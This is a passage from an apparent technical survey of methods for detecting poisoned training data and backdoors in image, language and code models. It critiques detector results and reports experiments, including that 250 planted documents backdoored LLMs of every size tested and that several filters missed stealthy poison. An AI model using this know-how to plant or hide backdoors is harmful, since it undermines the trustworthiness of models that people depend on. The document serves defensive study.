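| Negative reviews | 9% / 44% | 0.30 / 0.07 | 0.01 / 315.5 |

Clean images of the digit 4 split 70/30, as did the clean version of the merged class of 7s, 8s and 9s. The poisoned warning signs split 71/29, so any size limit that flags them will also flag these clean classes or come within a percentage point of doing so. Silhouette scores overlap too. No clean class scored above 0.11, but two poisoned ones scored 0.10 and 0.09. A threshold of 0.12 would catch the other eight of the ten poisoned classes with no false alarms, but choosing it requires already knowing which classes are poisoned. Chen and colleagues write that every poisoned class scored higher than the same class without poison, but their own figures show one exception, the warning signs, which scored 0.09 both times.

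For the warning signs, 2-means separated the planted images from the clean ones perfectly, but both quick ways of judging the clusters failed. The class was naturally varied, with signs for pedestrians, merging lanes and traffic lights, and Chen and colleagues had poisoned 30% of it with images from two other classes. Real datasets contain many classes that are at least as varied.

Retraining classified all ten groups correctly. The ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned groups and at least 3.5 for clean ones, so there is plenty of room to set a threshold. However, the method requires a training run for each suspected group, and it only detects wrong labels. It will probably miss planted examples that are correctly labelled, because the new network is likely to predict the same labels, and it will flag a batch of stop signs that a contractor mislabelled by mistake.

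### Ranking examples along the widest direction

Tran and colleagues' spectral signature algorithm scores each example in a class and removes those with the highest scores, rather than dividing the class into groups. The reviewer must supply $m$, an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples.

1. Train a network on the suspect data and compute the embedding $R(x_i)$ of every example.
2. In each class, subtract the average embedding $\bar{R}$ from every embedding.
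3. Find $v$, the direction in which the centred embeddings of the class spread most.
4. Give each example the score $\tau_i = \big((R(x_i)-\bar{R})\cdot v\big)^2$.
5. Remove the $1.5m$ examples with the highest scores from each class, and train a new network from scratch on the rest.

"Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks" tested its detection method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each of its ten classes. Each run added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to one class, with a coloured pixel or a small shape in each image as the trigger. In the worst of 36 runs, 57 of 250 planted images remained after the removal step, a recall of 77%. Retraining still reduced the attack success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%, because the remaining images were too few to keep the backdoor working. A network trained only on clean data gave the target output for 1.2% of the same test images. Partial removal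 does not always stop an attack, however, and the poison that Li and colleagues' caption filter missed was enough for one to work.

The run in which the most planted images survived also had the weakest backdoor. In runs where the attack had succeeded more than 95% of the time, at most four survived. This fits the intuition that a network that has learned the trigger well also separates planted examples further from clean ones. When Tran and colleagues planted cars in the merged class "pets", the algorithm removed all of them in all eight runs, but when they planted pets among the cars, between zero and six survived.

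These are good results for recall. Precision is another matter, because the algorithm removes images from every class, including the nine that contain no poison. With 500 poisoned images and $m = 500$, it removes 750 images from each of ten classes, or 7,500 in total. At most 500 of these can be poisoned, so precision cannot exceed 6.7%. The other 7,000 or more are clean, about 14% of all the clean images. A more modest $m$ doesn't help if there is also less poison: with 250 poisoned images and $m = 250$, the algorithm removes 3,750 images and the ceiling is still 6.7%. With $K$ classes of which one is poisoned, the ceiling is

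$$\frac{m}{1.5\,m\,K} = \frac{1}{1.5\,K}$$

or 0.67% for a dataset with 100 classes. On a clean dataset, the algorithm would remove just as many images, and all of them would be false positives.

Tran and colleagues wanted a clean model, so discarding many clean images along with the poisoned ones hardly mattered. Their networks correctly classified between 92% and 93% of ordinary test images before the removal step and did about as well after it. The false positives are a bigger problem for a reviewer who has to decide whether a supplier planted a backdoor, because at least 14 in every 15 of the 7,500 flagged images are clean. The algorithm is still used as a starting point, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts it for models trained on program code.

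### When the widest direction is the wrong one

Three years later, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) retested both methods in *SPECTRE*. They used CIFAR-10 and a network modelled on Tran and colleagues'. They planted images of trucks labelled "deer", with a single coloured pixel as the trigger, and measured the attack success rate after each defence had removed the images it flagged.

| Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
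|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |

In the bottom row, both older methods made the backdoor stronger. They discarded clean deer images but left most of the poison, so the poison became a larger share of the class.

The middle row is hard to reconcile with the 2018 results, in which the spectral signature algorithm removed at least 193 of 250 planted images in every run. The choice of layer may explain part of the difference. Tran and colleagues reported results for the layer at which their method removed the most poison on average, but a reviewer who doesn't know where the poison is can't identify that layer. Hayase and colleagues also used a single pair of classes for most of their tests, so their figures could be unusually bad for the older methods. Either way, the 2018 success depended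 on details of the set-up that a reviewer can't check.

Hayase and colleagues attribute the failures to the direction $v$. Photographs of deer differ in many ways, and the clean embeddings may spread far more along some harmless direction than along the line between clean and planted examples. In that case, $v$ follows the harmless direction, and the planted examples lie in the middle of the clean ones along it.

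Their remedy is to rescale the embeddings so that the clean ones spread equally in every direction, an operation called whitening. If $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the clean examples, each embedding $h_i$ becomes

$$\tilde{h}_i = \hat\Sigma^{-1/2}(h_i - \hat\mu)$$

After this step, unusually large spread in any direction is probably due to the planted examples. Because nobody knows which examples are clean, SPECTRE uses estimators from robust statistics, which recover the mean and covariance of the majority even when a small fraction of the data is bad. These estimators need many more examples than coordinates. A class of 5,000 images with 4,096 coordinates each is far too small, so the algorithm first keeps only the $k$ directions of greatest spread.

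In the test with 125 poisoned images, SPECTRE found none without whitening, 51 with whitening based on the ordinary covariance, and 124 with whitening based on a robust estimate of it.

The scoring is also new. Let $\tilde\Sigma$ be the covariance of all the whitened embeddings, clean and planted together. Without poison it would be close to the identity matrix $I$. The score of example $i$ is

$$\tau_i = \frac{\tilde{h}_i^\top Q\, \tilde{h}_i}{\mathrm{Tr}(Q)}, \qquad Q = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma - I)}{\|\tilde\Sigma\|_2 - 1}\right)$$

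The matrix $Q$ gives more weight to directions in which the data is more spread out than clean data should be. With $\alpha = 0$, all directions count equally and the score is the squared length of the vector divided by $k$. With a very large $\alpha$, only the widest direction counts, as in the algorithm of Tran and colleagues. Hayase and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 4 as a compromise. In one test with 500 poisoned images, using only the widest direction left 118 of them in the data, while setting $\alpha$ to 4 left none.

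SPECTRE also averages the same score over each class and treats the class with the highest average as the target. It picked the right class in every test where the attack worked on more than a third of the inputs. SPECTRE then removes $1.5m$ examples from that class only, which raises the maximum possible precision from 6.7% to 67%.

Hayase and colleagues tested SPECTRE in 15 settings with mislabelled poison, some designed to weaken the spectral signature, and it cut the attack success rate to 0.4% or less in all of them. In another nine settings, with correctly labelled poison, SPECTRE found every planted image. The spectral signature algorithm found all the planted images in two of those nine settings and fewer than a fifth in six of the other seven.

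SPECTRE needs no trusted data, because it estimates the clean covariance from the suspect data. However, it needs the number of poisoned examples, which few reviewers will know. It also always picks the class with the highest average score, so even in a clean dataset it would pick a class and remove examples from it.

### Comparing classes and pairs of features

All of these methods look at one class at a time. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, argue that a reviewer can learn more from all the classes together. Their method, SCAn, starts from the idea that an embedding has two parts:

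$$r = \mu_t + e$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the identity of class $t$ (whose face it is, or which traffic sign) and $e$ is the variation within the class (the pose, expression or lighting). SCAn assumes that $e$ follows the same distribution in every class. For example, people smile in much the same way, so photographs of many people show how photographs of one person should vary.

A poisoned class breaks this pattern because it contains two identities, $\mu_1$ for the real members and $\mu_2$ for the planted ones. SCAn estimates the shared variation from a small set of trusted examples. It then splits each class randomly into two groups, computes each group's identity, reassigns every example using the line that best separates the groups, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. If a likelihood-ratio test shows that two groups explain the embeddings much better than one, SCAn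 reports the class as poisoned.

Tang and colleagues designed SCAn for backdoors in which the trigger works only on inputs from a particular class, for instance a sticker that changes the label of stop signs but not of warning signs. The network then can't rely on the sticker alone, so its embedding of a planted image also depends on the rest of the picture and is closer to those of clean images. On a set of German traffic signs with 43 classes, the silhouette scores of activation clustering no longer distinguished the poisoned class from clean ones. In their experiments, the trusted set that SCAn needs was between 1% and 10% the size of the training set.

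The assumption about variation is reasonable for faces and traffic signs, where Tang and colleagues propose it. It is less obviously reasonable for film reviews, or for a collection with passport photographs in one class and holiday photographs in another. A clean class that contains two kinds of example could also fail the test.

SCAn, activation clustering and the spectral signature algorithm all compare averages, which works best when all the planted examples share one trigger and therefore shift in the same direction. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) addresses triggers that vary from one input to the next. Its method, Beatrix, uses Gram matrices, tables of products between pairs of features, to record which features tend to be active together. These combinations can differ even when two sets of embeddings have the same average. Beatrix then checks whether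 an example's table lies outside the normal range, which it needs a set of trusted clean examples to define. According to a later comparison by Gao, Peng and colleagues, *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, SCAn fails when the trigger varies, and Beatrix fails against an advanced attack with correctly labelled poison.

### Following each example through training

Gao and colleagues presented their method, Telltale, at the NDSS security conference in 2025. It doesn't use embeddings, but it addresses the problem that 2-means always returns two groups. After every pass through the data, Telltale records the loss of each training example, which measures how far the network's answer is from the label. The idea is that the network learns the ordinary task and the backdoor as two separate tasks, so the losses of clean and poisoned examples change differently during training.

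Poisoned examples had lower losses than clean ones when the trigger was a patch, but higher losses in one attack that kept the labels correct, so no simple rule captures the difference. Telltale therefore discards the early part of each loss curve, before the network has settled, compresses the rest with a small neural network, and applies a Fourier transform, which describes a curve by the oscillations it contains. It then clusters the results with DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points with enough close neighbours and leaves isolated points ungrouped. The reviewer doesn't set the number of groups, so DBSCAN can place a clean dataset in a single group.

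The choice of clustering algorithm mattered a great deal. When Gao and colleagues used 2-means instead, they still found 97% of the poisoned examples in one dataset, but they also flagged 51% of the examples in a clean dataset.

With DBSCAN, recall on CIFAR-10 ranged from 97.2% to 99.9% across four kinds of trigger, and at most 0.23% of clean images were wrongly flagged. Telltale does not require trusted data or knowledge of the poisoning rate. Gao and colleagues also tested it on small text classifiers, where it found 99.4% of the poisoned film reviews and 95.4% of the poisoned questions in a topic-classification dataset, with false-positive rates of 0.17% and 0.38%.

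When poison is rare, even a false-positive rate this low can leave the reviewer checking mostly clean images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the published rates correspond to roughly the following numbers of images.

| Poisoning rate of the training set | Poisoned images found | Clean images flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, patch trigger | 500 of 500 | 84 | 86% |
| 0.05%, correctly labelled poison | 24 of 25 | 305 | 7% |
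| None | – | 620 | 0% |

The attack in the middle row succeeded 98% of the time with only 25 poisoned images, so even poisoning rates this low are a concern. The abstract gives 0.61% as the highest false-positive rate in any evaluation, but the clean dataset in the bottom row produced 1.24%. That is still far lower than the rates for two rival methods from 2023 that use trusted data. ASSET flagged 37% of the same clean images, and CT flagged 6.6%.

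Gao and colleagues examined the detection errors, which few others have done. In one test, Telltale flagged 104 clean images, and the trained network misclassified 61 of them. Many false alarms are therefore probably odd or badly labelled pictures that the network never learned properly. Telltale also missed 67 poisoned images, but the trigger failed to produce the target output for 40 of these. Those 40 matter little to a reviewer who wants a safe model, but they matter as much as the rest to one who wants to know who supplied the poisoned images.

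### What the experimenter already knew

These recall figures come from experiments in which the researchers chose the poison themselves. The 99.9% recall applies to a patch on a small photograph, and a reviewer facing an unknown trigger cannot tell whether it resembles a tested one. Poison made to blend in with clean examples is harder to detect, and Gao and colleagues cite one such attack that evaded activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE and SCAn. The clean data was also easier than usual, because MNIST and CIFAR-10 contain few duplicates, templates or other oddities that could cause false alarms.

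Most of the experimenters also used their knowledge of the poisoning rate. If a reviewer runs the spectral signature algorithm on CIFAR-10 and guesses that at most 100 images are poisoned when 500 are, the algorithm removes 150 images from each class. Recall is then at most 30%, and the 350 or more planted images that remain are more than enough for a working backdoor. If the reviewer guesses 500 when only 50 are poisoned, the algorithm discards 7,500 images and precision is at most 0.7%. The size test of Chen and colleagues requires a similar guess. Telltale does not, but its clustering has other settings, which Gao and colleagues kept the same throughout.

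Finally, the datasets had labels. Much of these methods' success comes from splitting the data by class, which compares the planted examples with only a tenth of the clean data. In CIFAR-10, 500 planted images make up about 9% of their class but only 1% of the training set. By the condition of Tran and colleagues, the gap that guarantees separation is about 8 standard deviations within the class and about 25 across the whole training set, and the standard deviation itself would be larger for ten classes mixed together. Telltale can work without classes, and found all the poisoned photographs in a task where the network had to estimate a person's age, but it still needs a correct answer for each example to compute a loss. A collection of web pages or chat transcripts has no classes by which a reviewer could split it.

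## Controlled experiments on web images, instruction data and code

Captioned photographs, chat transcripts and program code have no classes to split by, so a reviewer has to search each collection as a whole, and the planted examples may be a tiny share of it. If 0.01% of the training set is poisoned, the separation condition of Tran and colleagues requires a gap of about 245 standard deviations, ten times the gap required at 1%.

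Errors are also harder to define. A stop sign labelled "speed limit" is wrong, but a photograph can have many correct captions, and a question can have many correct answers. Methods for these data therefore compare an example with its nearest neighbours instead of its class, or compare a response with one that another model wrote.

### The number of poisoned documents matters more than their share

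Earlier studies of poisoned language models assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that is a very large amount of text, which suggested that bigger models would be harder to attack. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) instead tested a fixed number of poisoned documents. The researchers were from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

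They trained models of four sizes from scratch, each on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and repeated every run with three random seeds, which made 72 models.

The backdoor was meant to let the model write normally until the trigger phrase appeared, then make it produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted the attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 or 500, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size.

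| Model parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor either one. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If the clean documents were about as long, the largest training set held about 155 million documents, and one in 620,000 was poisoned.

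The pattern also held for other behaviours. Souly and colleagues resumed training a published 6.9-billion-parameter model and planted a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. At poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (trained it further on a smaller dataset) to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success rate.

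These are narrow behaviours, and Souly and colleagues chose the first two because they could measure them without further training. They did not test whether a backdoor from the initial training survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. It is also unknown whether more complicated behaviour would require more documents, or whether the number stays constant for models with more than 13 billion parameters.

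Even so, the result means that a reviewer should check how many planted documents a filter leaves behind, as well as what share it removes. Suppose an attacker plants 5,000 documents and a filter removes 90% of them. The remaining 500 would have been enough to plant the backdoor in every model Souly and colleagues trained, however much clean data the dataset contained.

### Scoring an example against its neighbours

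A planted group this small barely affects the overall spread of a dataset, but it may still look unusual close up. Local outlier scores compare how isolated an example is with how isolated its neighbours are. For an example $q$, let $d_k(q)$ be the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, and let $N_k(q)$ be the set of its $k$ nearest neighbours. The *simplified local outlier factor* is

$$\text{SLOF}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(q)} \frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

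A score near 1 means $q$ is about as isolated as the examples around it, and a high score means $q$ is more isolated than they are.

With $k=2$ and points on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the nearest neighbours of the point at 10 are those at 4 and 3, so $d_2(10)=7$. Since $d_2(4)=2$ and $d_2(3)=1$, the point at 10 scores $\tfrac{1}{2}(7/2+7/1)=5.25$. The point at 2 scores 1, because $d_2$ is 1 for it and both of its neighbours. Multiplying every coordinate by ten would leave all the scores unchanged, so the method doesn't give examples high scores merely for being in a sparse region.

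The choice of $k$ matters when outliers come in groups. Adding two points at 10.1 and 10.2 lowers the score of the point at 10 from 5.25 to 1.5. The point at 10.1 scores 0.5, which makes it look more normal than any point in the original row. An attacker who plants many similar examples could produce such a group.

### Screening images with captions

CLIP (contrastive language-image pretraining) trains an image encoder and a text encoder together. In every batch of captioned images, training pulls each image's embedding towards its own caption's embedding and pushes it away from the other captions' embeddings. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) poisoned CLIP's training data and then screened it with local outlier scores. They used the 2.3 million image-caption pairs they could still download from CC3M, a collection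 of captioned web images. Most attacks were meant to make images with the trigger match the word "banana".

Poisoning 0.01% of the pairs, or about 230, with a patch as the trigger gave an attack success rate of 100%. Huang and colleagues trained a model on the poisoned collection, computed every image's embedding and scored the images. They report the probability that a random poisoned example scores higher than a random clean one, which would be 50% by chance.

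| Trigger | Image encoder | Poisoning rate of the training set | Attack success rate | Local outlier factor | Distance $d_k$ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | ResNet-50 | 0.01% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Patch | ViT-B/16 | 0.1% | 99.8% | 96.4% | 98.5% |
| Blended picture | ResNet-50 | 0.1% | 75.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Blended picture | ViT-B/16 | 0.1% | 95.8% | 88.4% | 99.7% |
| Patch, correct captions | ResNet-50 | 0.07% | 95.0% | 97.1% | 96.8% |
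| Patch, correct captions | ViT-B/16 | 0.07% | 19.0% | 71.5% | 69.2% |

The scores worked better with ResNet-50, an older type of network, than with ViT-B/16, a transformer. Huang and colleagues suggest using ResNet-50 to clean the data and then training any encoder on the rest. A more complex score, which also accounts for how many dimensions the data fill around each example, did about as well as the simple one.

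Detectors designed for labelled data were less reliable. Anti-Backdoor Learning, which flags examples with an unusually low loss, scored 28% on the first attack in the table, where chance is about 50%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the loss is noisy because it depends on which other pairs are in the batch. But noise alone wouldn't push the score so far below chance, so the poisoned pairs probably had higher losses than the clean ones.

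Even with detection scores above 99%, about 3,200 clean pairs in a collection this size rank above the average planted one. Huang and colleagues therefore removed the 10% of pairs with the highest anomaly scores and trained a new model from scratch on the rest. Attack success rates were below 1% for all but two attacks, where they were slightly higher. For the patch attack, removing 1% was enough. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed, partly because many of the discarded pairs were already useless for training. In some, the caption of a lost picture appeared with an image that read "this image is no longer available".

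In the original, unpoisoned CC3M, the same ranking also put similar pictures of a birthday cake with number-shaped candles near the top. These pictures appeared 798 times with an identical caption. Huang and colleagues suspected a natural backdoor and used a trigger-recovery method to reconstruct a patch from a model they had trained. Pasting the patch onto other photographs produced the cake label 92% of the time. A patch recovered from a public model, which the OpenCLIP project had trained on a larger collection, worked 99% of the time.

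Scoring took 15 minutes on four graphics processors, compared with 4 to 11 hours for the two older detectors. That excludes first training a model on the suspect data, which took about 100 processor-hours.

### Sparse in a batch, crowded in the whole set

Huang and colleagues observe that the 230 images with the same trigger form a tight cluster, far from the clean images. The planted images still look isolated because the scores are computed within random batches, not over the whole collection. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a planted image in a batch of 1,024 has no other planted image with it about 90% of the time. It then stands out because its nearest neighbours are clean images, which are far away.

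*DIFT* (AAAI 2026) reports the opposite pattern in contrastive learning on images alone, without labels or captions. This training pulls the embeddings of two distorted copies of the same picture together and, in most versions, pushes those of different pictures apart. Zhu, Jin and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training images, searched the whole set for neighbours, and found that the planted images had unusually close neighbours. Their method therefore flags examples whose $k$-th neighbour is unusually close.

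The two findings are compatible. The table gives the expected number of other planted images among those searched for each planted image.

| Dataset and poisoning rate | Whole set | Random batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| CC3M, 0.01% | about 230 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | about 500 | 10 |

With $k=16$, a planted image in either whole set has enough other planted images near it to fill its neighbourhood, so it looks crowded. In a CC3M batch, it looks isolated. In a CIFAR-10 batch, it would look crowded or isolated depending on whether $k$ was below or above about 10. But sampling can't explain everything, because Huang and colleagues report that their scores still worked at poisoning rates of up to 10%. At that rate, a batch would contain about 100 planted images, far more than the 16 neighbours in their illustration.

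Zhu and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for crowding by bounding the distance between the embeddings of two poisoned images. But the argument assumes that the attack shrinks distances in the embedding space, which is most of what it is meant to explain, so the experiments are better evidence.

DIFT runs during training and has five steps:

1. After each pass through the data, rank all the embeddings by density, defined as $1/d_k$, and keep the densest as candidates.
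2. Compare each candidate with ten trusted images from every class. Discard candidates that lie near the trusted images of some class, since clean images can be crowded too.
3. Repeat after later passes and keep only the candidates that recur, until the set stops changing.
4. Add other examples that closely resemble the remaining candidates, to catch planted images at the edge of the cluster.
5. Train the model briefly to push the flagged embeddings apart, then continue ordinary training without the flagged images.

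On CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, a common training method, the attack success rate fell from 99.0% to 2.0%, while accuracy fell only from 87.4% to 87.0%. The attack success rate fell to 5.3% or less in all nine combinations of dataset and training method for which the paper reports this attack in detail. An older defence, which filtered the data by density clustering and then retrained the model, left the rate between 37% and 75%.

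The low figures reflect both detection and the part of the fifth step that pushes embeddings apart. When Zhu and colleagues left that part out, the attack still succeeded 86.4% of the time on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR. A reviewer who used DIFT only to find poison would not get that benefit. The trusted images also need to cover every class, which is possible for CIFAR-10 but not for a collection of web images with no list of classes.

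### Comparing responses with a reference model

Datasets for fine-tuning language models pair prompts with responses. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents RFTC, a method that searches the responses because a trigger can vary more than the output it is meant to produce. RFTC uses word-frequency vectors instead of neural embeddings.

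First, a small reference model answers every prompt. RFTC splits the response in the dataset into short sentences and measures what percentage of each sentence's two-word sequences also occur in the reference answer. If $y_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th sentence of response $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the reference answer, and $P_2$ is this percentage, the response has the confidence

$$c_i = \min_j P_2(y_{i,j}, \hat{y}_i)$$

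Responses that score below 10 are suspicious. In one poisoned translation from the paper, "Get out of my way!" follows an ordinary sentence about a clerical assistant. The reference model's translation will probably share some word pairs with the ordinary sentence but none with the added one. The score uses the minimum rather than the average because one short insertion would hardly change the average of a long response.

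Many suspicious responses will be clean, since two good translations can differ. RFTC turns each suspicious response into a TF-IDF vector, which gives every word a number that is large if the word is common in that response and rare in the others. RFTC then runs $k$-means, the general form of 2-means, with up to ten groups. Poisoned responses should form compact groups because they repeat the same planted words, while clean responses have little in common. RFTC therefore treats the most spread-out group as clean and the rest as poison.

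The researchers tested RFTC on two sets of Chinese-to-English translations and one of questions and answers, with poisoning rates from 1% to 5% and three kinds of trigger: rare words, combinations of common words, and a sentence structure. In the main comparison, recall was between 95.9% and 99.8%, the false positive rate rounded to 0.0%, and the attack success rate fell to zero in Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on the cleaned data. In a later test with rare-word triggers in 1% of a 10,000-example sample, recall was only 65.4%.

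The two stages depend on each other. On these samples, the reference comparison alone flagged about 15% of the clean examples. Clustering alone flagged no clean examples at poisoning rates of 2% and 5%, but it flagged 23% to 44% of them at 1%. So when the poison is rare, even this kind of compact cluster is hard to find unless another check first removes most of the clean data.

On data without poison, RFTC flagged 4.74% of one translation set, 0.04% of the other and 9.42% of the question-answering set. The near-zero false-positive rates from the main comparison did not hold on clean data. As in activation clustering, the clustering algorithm can split clean data into groups, and RFTC then treats all but one of them as poison.

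The reference model can be much smaller than the one being fine-tuned. Chen and colleagues used a translation model with 78 million parameters, and replacing it with one of 610 million barely improved the filtering. When the reference model had only 2 million parameters, the comparison flagged twice as many clean examples. A reference model with a different backdoor of its own worked just as well.

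The method suits tasks with a narrow range of correct answers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that judging a response to an open-ended request is much harder. Two good replies to "plan a birthday party" might share hardly any two-word sequences, so the reference comparison would remove little. The poison in their experiments also repeated fixed wording. If the target output were an attitude or a type of coding error, the wording could differ each time, and these experiments provide no evidence that the word vectors would form a compact group.

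A reviewer therefore can't decide in advance what kind of anomaly to look for. The poison stood out in the CLIP study because it was isolated within a batch, but in the DIFT and RFTC experiments because it was crowded. In the earlier example with three points near 10, a search for isolated examples rates the middle point as more normal than average, while a search for crowded examples rates it as the most suspicious. Whether planted examples look isolated or crowded depends on how many there are, how many neighbours the score uses, how much of the data the reviewer searches at once, and whether the vectors represent images, prompts or responses. Looking for both would miss fewer planted examples, but it would also flag two kinds of unusual clean data instead of one.

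### Tuning spectral signatures for program code

Researchers who study poisoned code have mostly reused the spectral signature algorithm with settings from earlier papers. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* tests how well those settings work. The models summarised Python functions in a sentence, and the attacks aimed to make them always output the same false summary. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues used three kinds of trigger: a fixed change to the code, one that varied at random, and one adapted to each function. They tested each trigger at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, and without a defence all nine attacks succeeded 100% of the time.

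Versions of the algorithm for code often score examples along several of the directions in which the embeddings vary most, instead of only the top one. Le and colleagues tried seven values for the number of directions, two embedding models, and two percentages of data to remove. This gave 28 configurations in each of nine scenarios, or 252 combinations. For each combination, they retrained the model on the remaining data and measured the attack success rate again.

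They report that the usual settings were suboptimal in six of the nine scenarios, and that better settings lowered the attack success rate in those six by an average of 41.67 percentage points. But their figures show a lower rate in only five. In the sixth, both settings reduced the rate to 0%, and the average counts it as a zero difference. Some of the other differences were very large. For the randomly varying trigger at 5%, the attack succeeded every time with the usual settings but only 4.3% of the time with the best ones.

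But Le and colleagues chose the best settings after measuring the attack, which requires knowing the trigger. Even then, those settings left a success rate of 42% for the fixed trigger at 10% and 99% for the randomly varying one.

The number of directions mattered most when poison was rare. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the average attack success rate after cleaning was 97.8% with one to three directions and 10.8% with ten or more. This fits the theory, since a small planted group adds little variance and its direction is unlikely to be among the few with the most variance. At 5% and 10%, fewer directions did slightly better, but the difference was much smaller than the uncertainty in the averages. The results therefore support using many directions for rare poison much more strongly than using few for common poison.

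Le and colleagues also checked whether recall predicts how well a defence works. Researchers often use recall to choose settings because measuring it doesn't require retraining for each one. Over all combinations, the rank correlation between recall and the defence's success was 0.31, where 1 means that recall orders the settings perfectly and 0 that it gives no information. The correlation was 0.86 at a poisoning rate of 1% but close to zero at 5% and 10%.

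They recommend a different measure, the share of the remaining examples that are clean, which had a correlation of 0.76. It makes sense that the remaining data matters more than the removed data, because at the same recall, a dataset that was 10% poisoned keeps ten times as many planted examples as one that was 1% poisoned. However, when the poisoning rate and the amount of data removed are fixed, the two measures must rank the settings identically, so it is unclear why they differed so much within the 5% group. Reviewers can't compute either measure unless they already know which examples are poisoned.

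A smaller test on a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, shows that an attack may succeed even when nearly all the remaining examples are clean. With the randomly varying trigger in 1% of the data, 99.957% of the remaining examples were clean, which implies that the algorithm had removed roughly 96% of the poison. The attack still succeeded every time. With more directions, the share of clean examples was the same to three decimal places, but the attack success rate was 50%. The first result is consistent with what Souly and colleagues found, that a small absolute number of poisoned examples can be enough to plant a backdoor. The difference between the two results suggests that which examples remain also matters.

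Le and colleagues examined the poisoned functions that the algorithm had missed and found that ordinary properties of the code had affected the scores. The missed functions were longer and had more branches than the detected ones when the embeddings came from the CodeBERT model, but were shorter and simpler with embeddings from CodeT5. The study covers one task in one programming language, so the best settings may well differ for other tasks and languages.

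### Text filters on crowdsourced examples

Companies sometimes collect fine-tuning data from their users, which lets strangers add examples. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 benign mathematics questions and answers and tested whether existing filters could find them. The poisoned examples were meant to make the fine-tuned model reveal other contributors' data, and each read like an ordinary contribution on the right subject.

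Furukawa and Oprea used three anomaly detectors for text. CVDD learns a description of normal text and measures how far each example departs from it. DATE trains a model on artificial tasks about words and sequences, and SIK converts text embeddings into a form that makes isolated examples easier to find. The researchers ran each detector on the instructions alone, the responses alone and the two together. They set the threshold to flag 2% of the examples. This matches the true poisoning rate, which a reviewer would not normally know. They also asked a language model to judge the quality and safety of every example.

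Five of the nine detector settings found no poison at all. These were the other five results:

| Filter | Text examined | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | Responses | 38.8% | 36.9% |
| CVDD | Instructions and responses | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| DATE | Instructions | 40.0% | 2.0% |
| SIK | Responses | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Language-model judge | Instructions and responses | 4.1% | 1.7% |

Flagging examples at random would give a precision of about 2%, so only the two CVDD results are better than chance. DATE must have flagged about 2,000 examples to find 40 poisoned ones at 2% precision, so its recall is less impressive than it looks. Flagging that many is also hard to reconcile with a 2% threshold.

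All of these filters look for text that is unusual or unsuitable, and this poison was neither. Furukawa and Oprea did not test methods that examine a model trained on the suspect data, such as spectral signatures, so those might have done better. The most accurate filter they tested, CVDD on responses, missed about 60% of the poisoned examples, and nearly two-thirds of the examples it flagged were benign.

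## What two-dimensional maps of embeddings show and hide

Before testing embeddings, reviewers often draw each example as a dot on a plane and look for islands, which are groups of dots surrounded by empty space. Chen and colleagues published plots like this with activation clustering, and the evidence that triggered inputs lie outside the normal region of a Qwen model comes from such a plot. An embedding has hundreds or thousands of coordinates and a plane has two, so every map loses most of the information in the vectors, and which information it loses depends on how the reviewer draws it.

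### Maps from principal components

Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the embeddings spread most, then the direction of greatest spread at right angles to it, and so on. A principal-component map plots the embeddings along the first two directions. Its horizontal axis is the direction $v$ of the spectral signature test, computed here for the whole collection. Two dots can be closer together than their vectors are, but never further apart, so any gap on the map also exists in the original embeddings.

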